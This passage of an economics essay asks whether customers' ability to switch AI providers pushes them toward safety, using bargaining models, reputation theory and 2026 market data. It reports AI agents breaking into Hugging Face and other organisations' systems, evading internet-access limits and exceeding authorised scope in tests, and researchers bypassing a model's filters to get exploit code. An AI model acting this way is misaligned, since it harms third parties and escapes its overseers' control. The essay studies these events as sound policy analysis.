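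This result is a problem for the argument from switching, since a provider with more bargaining power invests more in safety. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. A rival gives each customer a better fallback in negotiations, which lowers the fee. It does not change how much the customer values a little more safety, so the provider's investment stays the same. The threat of leaving therefore saves customers money without making the model safer. Providers even need switching to be somewhat difficult, because otherwise price competition would eliminate their profit from serving customers.

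Market discipline depends on safer providers attracting more customers, which the sketch leaves out. Firms and providers are matched before bargaining starts, at random in the simplest version, so a provider's safety has no effect on how many customers it gets. A model in which firms chose their provider partly for its safety could well produce a different result.

Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards, for the provider or for the firms, don't reduce investment and can raise it. But strict standards lower profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

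His analysis covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data and excludes catastrophic risks. He assumes that the firms are alike, that the AI model changes their costs too little to drive any of them out of business, and that more safety training never makes the model less useful. In an appendix, he adds harm to consumers that no company pays for. This changes the amount of safety that would be best for society but not the companies' choices, because the harm does not affect anyone's profits.

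### A model of switching costs and monitoring

Tsoy assumes that firms know how much safety training the provider has done. In practice, someone has to gather evidence about how a model behaves, and customers who can't easily leave have less reason to do so. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem with one provider, one customer and a regulator that can impose a penalty only when it has evidence.

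The provider chooses t, how easily others can audit its model, and e, how much it does to prevent harm. The customer buys the model if t reaches a fixed minimum, such as a documentation requirement, and then chooses m, how closely to monitor the model. The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the risk without any prevention. The chance of obtaining usable evidence is

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

This chance rises with both auditability and monitoring, and α and β measure how strongly each one matters. The provider's expected penalty is

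λF × (θ − e) × (p + Δ)

Here λF is the scale of the penalty and Δ is the additional exposure from independent audits. The customer bears some of the harm, in proportion to κ. If it has evidence, it can recover only a fraction δ/(1 + s) of its loss, where s is the switching cost. A higher s makes evidence less valuable to the customer, because a customer who plainly can't leave is in a weak position to demand compensation.

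Auditability beyond the required minimum would cost the provider money and expose it to more penalties without benefiting it, so the provider stops at the minimum. When switching costs rise, the customer monitors less, the regulator gets less evidence, the expected penalty falls and the provider does less to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, in which the provider meets the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

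The paper illustrates this with a starting risk of 0.6, a minimum auditability of 0.2 and most other quantities set to 1. These values do not come from data.

| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Independent audits (Δ) | Monitoring (m) | Prevention (e) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching with audits | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

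Easier switching reduces expected harm by about 27%. Setting s to 0 in the same equations lowers it to about 0.21, so more than a third of the original expected harm would remain even with no switching cost. The audits alone produce the zero in the last row, because a Δ of about 0.42 is enough to eliminate the harm at any switching cost.

In this model, a provider that meets the minimum requirement earns the same revenue whatever it does about harm, so customers do not discipline it by taking their money away. Easier switching helps only because customers then gather more evidence, which the regulator uses to impose penalties. If the penalty were zero, the provider would spend nothing on prevention, even if its customers could leave easily.

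When the harm falls on outsiders, κ approaches zero in the equations, and the customer has nothing to recover and stops monitoring. Expected harm in the example is then about 0.42 at every switching cost. A retailer that could switch for free would do no more to prevent the hospital break-in than one that could not switch at all.

Burnat and Davidson leave out competition between providers, deliberate misuse and the reputation a provider builds over time. They also assume that everyone knows the risk in advance and that customers base their purchases on auditability alone. If customers refused to buy from a provider that prevented too little harm, it would have another reason to prevent more.

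### Reputation as a bond

Neither model includes a provider that loses future sales because it let its customers down, but an older theory does. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) asks when a seller would keep its promises about quality if no court could enforce them. It assumes that buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but that they learn it in use and immediately tell one another. In that case, a seller who cheats one buyer loses all future sales of any product whose quality buyers can't judge in advance.

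Even such well-informed buyers can't keep a seller honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. Honest sellers then earn no surplus, so a seller who cheats has no future profit to lose. Buyers have to pay enough for honest sellers to earn a steady surplus. If that surplus is R a year and the interest rate is r, it is worth R/r today. A seller who cheats earns a larger surplus, G, for one year and nothing afterwards, which is worth G/(1 + r) today. The seller stays honest if

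R/r > G/(1 + r)

At an interest rate of 10%, a seller with a surplus of $10 million a year will stay honest unless it could make more than $110 million from a single year of cheating.

The surplus attracts new sellers, but they can't compete by cutting prices, because buyers distrust a price too low to keep a seller honest. Sellers compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if buyers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. This spending works like a bond, a deposit forfeited by breaking a promise. Klein and Leffler add that production equipment can serve the same purpose if the owner can't resell it for what it cost.

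Frontier providers have a lot at stake. A provider can't recover what it spent training a model nobody trusts, though it could probably lease its computing power to someone else.

Easy switching can both strengthen and weaken such a bond. It lets customers punish a careless provider quickly, but it also increases competition, which pushes prices towards costs and leaves the provider with less future profit to lose. Falling prices do not prove that the bond is shrinking, because the cost of running models may be falling too.

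The bond also works only if buyers eventually discover what they bought. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect clothes before paying, but they learn the quality of a wine only by drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, coined the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. Experts often sell such goods, and their customers frequently can't verify what they received (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). MacLeod, surveying research on how businesses enforce agreements, concludes that the efficiency of relying on repeat purchases depends heavily on the kind of good.

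A customer learns how fast a model is by using it, but could use it for years without learning how well it resists misuse by strangers. That resistance is closer to a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Suppose a provider could save $50 million by skimping on safety tests, and customers had only a 5% chance of finding out. Ignoring interest, the provider would need to have more than $1 billion of future profit at stake for the expected loss to exceed the saving. If customers were certain to find out, that threshold would fall to $50 million.

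Customers can't learn much about a provider's safety from a clean record. Suppose one provider has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and another has a 2% chance. The first has a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident, and the second has an 82% chance, so customers who compared their records after ten years would probably see no difference.

Klein and Leffler mention other conditions under which reputation fails to keep quality high. If buyers can't tell which firm made a product, each firm bears only part of the damage that its poor quality does to the industry's reputation. A seller known to be closing on a certain date has no later sales to protect. A provider close to running out of money could be in a similar position, and might skip tests it would otherwise pay for.

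The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but providers may not. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic tells investors it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release. Anthropic also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Fear of losing customers could lead a provider to look harder for such flaws, or to avoid looking if it would have to disclose what it found.

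### When customers leave because of safeguards

A safeguard may cost a retailer money every day without any benefit the retailer can see. Suppose, in another invented example, that a provider adds a filter against hacking, which wrongly blocks 1 in 200 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly requests. The retailer's staff have to deal with 500 extra complaints at $6 each, or $3,000 a month. If a rival provider has no such filter and switching costs $30,000, the retailer will recover the cost of switching in ten months.

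The provider has to weigh these departures against the ones that would follow a failure. Take the provider with a $10 billion margin, and suppose the filter would prevent one failure a year with an expected loss of $100 million. If 2% of its business stays away while the filter is in place, the provider loses $200 million a year, so it would do better without the filter even if the filter cost nothing to build.

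Suppose switching becomes easier, and twice as many customers leave in either case. The filter now saves the provider $200 million and costs it $400 million, so the net loss from keeping it doubles from $100 million to $200 million. Easier switching widens the gap between the two reactions, which gives a provider whose customers dislike safeguards more than they fear failures more reason to remove them.

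Delay can have the same effect as refusals. Most of the traffic Vercel recorded ran on models less than two months old, so a provider that spends two extra months on safety tests could miss much of the period when customers want its model most. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures. A provider would lose fewer customers by waiting if its rivals were cautious too.

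Many safeguards don't bother customers. A provider can protect its model's parameters from theft, or look for criminals among its users, without blocking any of the retailer's requests. Customers would notice such measures only if they raised the price.

Easy switching can also reward a provider for making its safeguards more precise. A filter that wrongly blocked 1 in 2,000 requests would cost the retailer $300 a month, which is too little to justify a $30,000 switch. But the provider can reduce false alarms either by improving the filter or by setting it to let through a larger share of dangerous requests. The retailer would be equally pleased either way and probably couldn't tell which the provider had done.

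### When safety sells

Customers will pay for safety when they bear the losses themselves. Suppose a bank's coding agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting records that would cost $20 million to restore, while a rival's agent has a 0.2% chance. The bank's expected loss is $200,000 a year with the first agent and $40,000 with the second. If the bank trusts these estimates, it should be willing to pay up to $160,000 a year more for the safer agent.

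All five premises have a fair chance of holding here. The bank will notice that the records are gone, and its logs should show which agent deleted them. It has a strong reason to care, and it can test both agents on a copy of its systems before choosing. If many banks choose the safer agent, the other provider could lose more than it would have spent on making its own agent safer. Burnat and Davidson similarly expect easier switching to help most in industries where customers are heavily exposed to harm and know how to monitor for it.

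The safety the bank buys may also benefit outsiders, because training that keeps an agent within its permissions at the bank may make it less likely to access a stranger's computer without permission. Such benefits are limited to the kinds of safety that customers want for themselves. A bank gains nothing when a model refuses to help someone make a biological weapon, and it won't pay extra for that refusal unless it has a legal or ethical reason to.

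Potential victims can also be customers, but leaving doesn't always protect them. A hospital might use the same model that criminals use to attack hospitals, and it would care a great deal whether the model helps those criminals. If the hospital moves to another provider, the criminals can still use the old one, and the hospital's records are no safer. To get the old provider to change the model for everyone, the hospital would have to persuade enough other customers to leave or complain.

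## What customers did after safety failures and after safety restrictions

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Their customers could have moved much of their work elsewhere within weeks, yet slightly more American businesses were paying each company in October than in June. Businesses objected far more strongly to one of Anthropic's safeguards, which was to keep records of how they used its newest model, than to the break-ins. Anthropic softened the safeguard within three months.

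### Demand before and after the incidents

On 16 July Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that it had been attacked earlier that month. Four days later OpenAI concluded that agents it was testing had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

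In September OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, though press reports gave different reasons. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

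The attack on Hugging Face and the three Anthropic incidents happened during the providers' own tests, so a retailer's support agent would have kept working as before. The table lists each event with Ramp's figures for the first full month after it became public.

| What happened | Date | Public disclosure | Businesses paying OpenAI and Anthropic | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, with fuller reports on 26 August | August: 39.8% and 43.8% | Top 1% of firms spent 9.7% less per employee |
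| Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | August: as above | As above |
| OpenAI paused some training over safety concerns | August | 18 August | September: 40.6% and 43.8% | Top 1% spent 11.7% more per employee; spending on Anthropic's tokens fell 13% |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | September | By 25 September | October: 40.6% and 44.8% | Spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic |
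| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September | 28 September | October: as above | As above |

Ramp's index put OpenAI at 39.5% of businesses and Anthropic at 42.4% in June, before the incidents. In July the figures were 39.7% and 43.5%. From June to October, OpenAI gained 1.1 percentage points and Anthropic gained 2.4. Each month's figures come from the following month's edition of the index.

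Ramp revises its figures for earlier months, so very small changes mean little. In its September edition, Ramp put OpenAI's share at 39.8% for August. In the October edition, Kharazian reported that the share had risen by 1.12 points to 40.6%, which implies a revised August figure of about 39.5%. Compared with the 39.7% first published for July, OpenAI's share rose by 0.1 points or fell by about 0.2 in the month after the attack became public, depending on which August figure is used.

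A large departure would still have been visible. If 5% of OpenAI's customers had left in August and nobody had replaced them, its adoption figure would have dropped from 39.7% to 37.7%. If 1% had left, the figure would have dropped by only 0.4 points, and new customers could easily have hidden that. Yet losing an extra 1% would have raised cancellations by about a quarter, because each company was already losing about 4% of its customers a month in January.

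Spending is a more sensitive measure. Total spending on tokens in Ramp's data rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over August and September combined, according to Freedom Bunker. In September, Ramp offered several explanations for the fall among the heaviest spenders: engineers take holidays in August, prices had come down, and some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff. A month later, Kharazian dismissed the holidays as a cause because the number of tokens had kept rising while spending stalled.

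Rising token use suggests that businesses weren't giving up on AI, but it can't show whether they were switching providers, since that would leave the total unchanged. OpenAI's sales suggest that its customers weren't leaving in large numbers. Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by 35% between the start of the quarter and late August, and credits the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI later put its growth for the full quarter at more than 70%.

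The only large fall was at Anthropic, where spending on tokens dropped by 13% in September. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose slightly, so customers apparently stayed but spent less. At the start of that month, Anthropic had cut the price of typical work on Fable, its most expensive model, by about 25%. But Fable accounted for only about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's models, so the price cut would explain a fall of roughly 3% if usage had stayed the same. Customers may also have moved to cheaper Claude models or to OpenAI. Some could have been reacting late to the July disclosure, since a business that decided to leave in early August might have needed until mid-September to finish the move.

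The October figures are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's share of businesses stayed flat while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points, but spending on tokens grew faster at OpenAI. Even if OpenAI had clearly lost business, customers might have objected to how its agents behaved, or they might have wanted the new model that OpenAI had decided not to release.

Some businesses talked about depending less on the leading providers. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that the run of "rogue AI" incidents made companies more afraid that a model would copy or publish their data. Some were considering open-weight models that they could run on their own equipment. Ramp's data show little sign of a rush to open-weight models. The share of AI-spending businesses using model-serving platforms, Ramp's rough measure of interest in these models, rose by about 0.26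 percentage points a month between January and June. It rose by 0.2 points in July and about 0.3 in August, about the same pace as before the attack.

The fear Forlini describes is also about the customer's own data. A company could bring its AI work in-house to protect that data without caring much about what happened to Hugging Face.

### What could hide a reaction

Falling prices may have hidden some of the customers' reaction to the attack. Suppose a business was alarmed enough to move a tenth of its work away from OpenAI, but lower prices led it to use AI for a quarter more work overall. It would then buy 12.5% more tokens from OpenAI than before (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125), so OpenAI's usage figures would rise even though it had lost business because of the attack.

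A provider might also cut its prices to keep customers from leaving after a safety failure. The failure would then lower its profit margin without reducing adoption. OpenAI may have cut prices in late July for this reason, though competition from a new Chinese model is at least as good an explanation.

New models came out at the same time, including GPT-5.6 in July, the month of the attack. Kharazian told Hammond that GPT-5.6 was so good, and Fable so disappointing, that the two companies' fortunes had reversed. A customer might have disapproved of OpenAI's conduct and still wanted its new model, and an outside observer couldn't distinguish that customer from one who had never heard of the attack.

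OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their failures within two weeks of each other, so a business that wanted to leave one of them over safety had no obvious reason to prefer the other. It could have switched to Google or a smaller company, but it would not have known whether their models were safer.

Many customers may also have learned of the attack late. On ChinaTalk, a podcast about technology and politics, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that people had noticed the incident by mid-August but it "wasn't huge yet". It drew far more attention after fuller reports appeared and AI safety became a national political story in September. On the same programme, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, doubted that the public cared much even then. Sun thought people did care, though not enough for it to be one of their main voting issues. If she is right about the timing, the July and August figures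 mostly cover customers who had barely heard the news.

The hardest problem is the lack of a comparison group. All customers could read the news at the same time, so nobody knows how much OpenAI would have grown without the attack. Customers may not have reacted at all to the news, or growth for the quarter may have been 70% when it would have been 80% without their reaction.

### A study that could separate the causes

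Researchers would learn more from the records of individual firms than from adoption rates. They could start with businesses that were paying both companies in June and measure the share of each firm's tokens that went to OpenAI each week. Some of these firms also kept models or data on Hugging Face, so the attack concerned them more directly. The others could be the comparison group, because they faced the same prices and new models.

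Suppose OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 46% among firms that used Hugging Face and from 50% to 49% among the rest. The estimated extra effect of exposure to the attack would be

(46 − 50) − (49 − 50) = −3 percentage points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the attack, which researchers could check by comparing the groups over the preceding months. Researchers would also need to account for the kind of work each firm does, since firms that use Hugging Face probably employ more engineers and may adopt new models sooner. The method would also miss any reaction common to both groups. If every firm had moved 5% of its work away from OpenAI in response to the attack, the estimated effect would be zero.

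A gateway could avoid that problem by running an experiment. It could show a random half of its customers a short factual notice about a provider's recent safety failures when they chose a model, and show the other half nothing. Any lasting difference between the two groups' choices would be the effect of knowing about the failures. Repeating the test with a notice about an outage would show how much more customers care about reliability than about harm to strangers. Gateway customers switch more readily than most, so the result would probably overstate the effect on businesses in general.

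Ramp could publish weekly cancellations for each provider, which would help without any experiment. The most useful weeks would be those when the public knew of only one company's failure. That period lasted from 16 to 30 July at most.

### Users who balked at Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with filters that screen for dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mint reported that some users balked at these restrictions. The filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, such as a medical question or an engineer's request for help securing her own company's software.

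Businesses were slow to adopt Fable 5. It accounted for 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models in its first month, and Hammond found that its share was still about 11% in late August. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models. Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, soon overtook Fable 5 in spending.

Price and availability may also have affected these figures, so they are not a reliable measure of how much customers dislike safeguards. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as Sol, and the US government had it withdrawn for part of June. Analysts and investors told Hammond that uptake was slow mainly because of the price and because older models could do most of the work businesses needed. Ramp likewise concluded that Fable 5's price had reached an upper limit on what businesses would pay. Kharazian partly blamed Anthropic's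 data retention rules, but nobody has separated the effect of the filters from that of the price.

Anthropic's response is better evidence that the complaints mattered. *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the next version, released on 1 September, as an answer to customers' feedback about price, data retention and safeguards. The company reported that its revised biology filters intervened 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. It also said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters.

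Anthropic explained that part of the 60% reduction came from a new rule that let Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in software, which the old filters had restricted. The model still may not turn those weaknesses into attacks. The new rule may well be better, since defenders need to find faults in order to repair them, but it means the 60% figure doesn't measure improved accuracy alone.

Anthropic also commissioned outside testing and reported no evidence of a critical way around the new cybersecurity filters. This gives some reassurance that the company had not simply given in, although the conclusion is Anthropic's own.

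Two features made the remaining restrictions less disruptive for customers. When a request triggers a filter, it usually goes to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead of failing, so the customer gets an answer from a somewhat weaker model. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, to security specialists and life scientists it has vetted. This gives customers with a good reason to use the restricted abilities less cause to demand them for everyone, though Anthropic decides which reasons are good.

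### The contest over zero data retention

The stronger objections were about record-keeping. Under zero data retention, a provider does not keep a customer's requests or the model's replies after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they handle other people's confidential information, and laws or contracts may limit who can hold it. Businesses also worry that a provider could learn their trade secrets, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data without permission.

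Zero retention makes some kinds of misuse harder to detect. A question about weaknesses in a company's software could come from someone hired to protect it, and so could a later question about what its security tools can detect, so a monitor that sees only one request at a time has little reason to stop either. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

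Flagging only users who ask both questions can greatly reduce the number of honest people flagged. Suppose a provider has a million honest users, and in a given month 1 in 1,000 asks the first question and 1 in 1,000 asks the second. A monitor that flagged either question would flag about 2,000 honest people. If the two questions were unrelated, only about one honest user would ask both. In practice the number would be higher, because security staff have good reasons to ask both, but the monitor would still flag far fewer people. It can detect the combination only if someone has kept the earlier request.

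Anthropic began keeping customers' requests and its models' replies for 30 days when it released Fable 5. The rule applied to its most capable models wherever customers bought them, including through cloud platforms. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for those models and that they could not opt out. Businesses could keep their old terms only by staying on older models.

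PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* recounts a report from the day after the announcement that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. A consultant told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic, a relationship that gave him no obvious reason to exaggerate. In July the heads of Microsoft and Palantir publicly warned businesses that they could lose their know-how by relying on frontier providers. Microsoft sells competing AI products, so its warning also served its commercial interests.

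Anthropic knew that it might lose customers over the rule. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. But it called the records essential for catching sophisticated attacks spread over many requests.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention to eligible business customers. It noted that some recent models were available only to customers who let the provider keep sensitive content, a fairly clear reference to Anthropic. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that serious risks may show only across several interactions, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to look for them.

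The next day Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic would let businesses keep the 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, according to the source, so OpenAI's offer can't have been the only cause, though it may have affected the timing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says those consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important.

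The two companies ended up with similar designs, in which the customer can store the records and hold the encryption keys while automated systems search for patterns of misuse. OpenAI requires customers who use its monitoring with zero retention to set up their own storage, so "zero retention" in this case means that the customer keeps the records and the provider doesn't.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems differ in who learns of a problem. OpenAI receives a short signal giving the kind and severity of the suspected misuse and can decide whether to act, but its staff don't see the content. Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. That should work well when a thief has stolen a bank employee's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer were a front company set up by the attackers, though Anthropic also has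 eligibility screening, real-time filters and usage rules to catch such a company. Even with these safeguards, an attack divided among accounts at several businesses could still be harder to recognise if each business kept its records separate.

Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement less than CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests. In November, 30-day retention remained the default for Anthropic's most capable models, according to the company's *Covered Models*. Eligible businesses could use Fable with zero retention for their own internal work while they waited for the new system, and Anthropic could withdraw the option if someone misused it.

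Safety suffered most clearly during that waiting period. Anthropic offered the temporary option at the beginning of September and still offered it after releasing Fable 5.2 on 9 November. For more than two months, some customers could use its most capable widely available model without the records that Anthropic had called essential in August. These customers' good reputations and the real-time filters made this less risky than offering the same terms to everyone.

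Competition may have improved the final result as well as weakening the original rule. Without pressure from customers, Anthropic might have kept holding sensitive records itself, which turned out to be unnecessary. Privacy also protects the patients and bank clients whose information passes through these models. If the new systems detect misuse as well as the old rule did, customers will have gained privacy with little loss of safety. Outsiders will need tests of the systems to know whether they do, because neither company's customers can see how many attacks the monitoring misses.

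Still, the bargaining was uneven. The banks and technology companies that wanted more control over their data had lawyers, large budgets and a rival offer, while the people an undetected attack might harm were represented only if a customer happened to share their interests.

### What customers say and what they do

A 2024 Menlo Ventures survey seems to offer only weak evidence that customers care about safety more than their behaviour suggests. It asked organisations why they moved to a new model. In the figures Willison quotes, security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). These add up to well over 100%, so respondents could evidently give more than one reason, and a two-point lead over price is too small to mean much.

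The phrase "security and safety" also covers very different concerns. A bank would choose it if it worried about leaks of its clients' data or about criminals using the model against hospitals. Only the second concern is about harm to strangers, and the survey figure can't show how many respondents had it.

In the same passage, Menlo describes businesses leaving GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became the best available. They chose based on performance, whatever reasons they gave. In 2026, businesses again seemed to respond mainly to price and quality, for example by choosing Opus 5 over Fable 5.

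The survey may still be consistent with customers' behaviour if respondents took "security" to mean their own security. Microsoft restricted a model the day after its terms changed, without waiting for harm to occur. Businesses that behave this way could truthfully list security among their main reasons for switching and still keep buying from a provider whose test agents had attacked another company. A better survey would have separate questions about data privacy, mistakes that harm the customer and misuse that harms other people. Researchers would then compare each firm's answers with its spending after each kind of incident.

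### Consumers who left over a military contract

Early in 2026 some consumers said they were leaving ChatGPT because of OpenAI's contract with the US military. They were not reacting to an outage or a data leak, so their protest is a better test than the retention dispute of whether people will leave a provider on principle. Individuals can also act on principle more easily than businesses, because they don't have to justify the decision to a manager.

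Anthropic's rapid growth that spring is poor evidence that the protest worked. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reported on 11 February that Anthropic was already gaining business subscribers in January, and Ramp's data show its share of businesses rising since the previous spring. Those figures cover only what businesses pay for, so they leave out people who use free tools, including most of the consumers who might join a boycott.

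OpenAI had no lasting net loss of business customers. Freedom Bunker notes that the share of firms in Ramp's data paying OpenAI was the same in October 2026 as a year earlier. Any firms that left over the contract in the spring had either returned or been replaced by others by the autumn. OpenAI lost its lead to Anthropic over that year, but Anthropic's rise began before the protest.

Total user counts are too coarse to show whether the people who left stayed away. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in the autumn. If five million people had left for good, they would be about 0.4% of that number, and ordinary growth would soon have hidden the loss. Losing free users would also not have reduced subscription revenue. Much better evidence would be the number of paying subscribers who cancelled during the protest and how many of them had resubscribed six months later.

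## Whether a failed provider can be replaced

Someone who left ChatGPT in protest could expect a rival assistant to have enough capacity, because most users stayed. So can a retailer that moves its support agent to a new provider in an ordinary month. But if a provider stopped serving everybody, its customers couldn't count on rivals having enough capacity, because they would all need a replacement at once.

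### If a whole provider stops

Suppose a provider does a share s of all the work that customers send to frontier models, and its rivals do the remaining 1 − s. If it stops and customers still want as much work as before, the rivals' output has to grow by

s / (1 − s)

If the failed provider had 40% of the market, its rivals would have to go from 60 units of work to 100, an increase of 67%. The table applies the formula to the market shares estimated by Tully et al. and Wang et al.

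| Provider that stops | Share of spending (%) | Growth needed from the others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Tully and colleagues) | 21 | 27 |
| OpenAI (Tully and colleagues) | 27 | 37 |
| Anthropic (Tully and colleagues) | 40 | 67 |
| OpenAI (Wang and colleagues) | 56 | 127 |

Shares of spending are only a rough guide to shares of computing power. If the provider with 40% of spending charged twice as much as its rivals for the same amount of computing, it would do only 25% of the computing, and the others would have to grow by 33% to replace it.

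Rivals would find it hard to replace a failed provider's output quickly, because providers reserve computing power years ahead. Suppose the failed provider supplied 40 units and its rivals supplied 60. If the rivals could raise their output by 15% at short notice, they would replace 9 of the 40 lost units, and customers who relied on the other 31 would have to wait. The rivals might raise prices or serve customers with reserved capacity first, so a small retailer would probably wait longer than a bank.

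The failed provider's machines would usually still exist, and much of Anthropic's computing power belongs to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. If rivals could take over half of a failed provider's capacity, they would need to expand their own by only 33% instead of 67%. The handover would take time because engineers would have to adapt software written for one kind of chip to another. If the provider had only run out of money, a cloud company might be able to keep running the same models, and customers would hardly have to move, but this wouldn't help if the models themselves were dangerous.

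Multihoming, or using more than one provider, lets each customer switch faster because much of the preparation is already done, but it doesn't add computing capacity. Suppose 1,000 retailers have chosen the same second provider, which has room for 100 of them. Each retailer's plan would work if tested alone, but most would fail if all the retailers had to switch on the same day.

On 4 June 2024, Claude and the search engine Perplexity had trouble during a long ChatGPT outage. TechCrunch suggested that displaced users had overwhelmed them, though other causes were possible. A customer can reduce the risk that its backup will be overloaded by paying a second provider to reserve capacity. This adds to total capacity only if the provider keeps machines free, which means charging for computing power that is normally idle.

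### Eighteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to the two models for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models kept working.

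The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied but disputed the need for a recall, arguing that the bypass was narrow and exposed only abilities that other public models already had.

Many customers could return to an older Anthropic model. Suvrankar Datta, who leads a medical AI laboratory in India, said in Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* that his team had dropped its plans to test Fable and was "moving back to Opus 4.8 completely". Another founder, Akshat Jain, thought it lucky that the withdrawal came after only three days, because after a month companies would have built workflows and assigned budgets around the model.

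Some work went to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in the same week. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, used OpenRouter's traffic data to argue that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% at the end of June, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%.

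The same data show a milder change in token counts than in shares. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion, and was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable came out. GLM's traffic reached about 2.1 trillion tokens a week, more than six times what Anthropic lost, so most of it must have come from elsewhere. The zero figure for GLM is also wrong, because the article's own daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total.

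GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted users even without the American restrictions, because it was cheap and good at programming. Chen and Soni of Reuters quoted experts who thought the restrictions had added to demand. One expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement" of OpenAI and Anthropic, and another said large companies usually need several months to migrate an AI system.

Posts on Reddit and Hacker News described programmers leaving Anthropic in anger, but nobody has verified a mass departure. Anthropic's share of businesses in Ramp's data kept rising in July. Writing about that month's figures, Kharazian concluded that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic (reported in Fortune, 2026). Opus 4.8, the model Datta's team had returned to, still received 28% of spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to the breakdown Willison reproduces.

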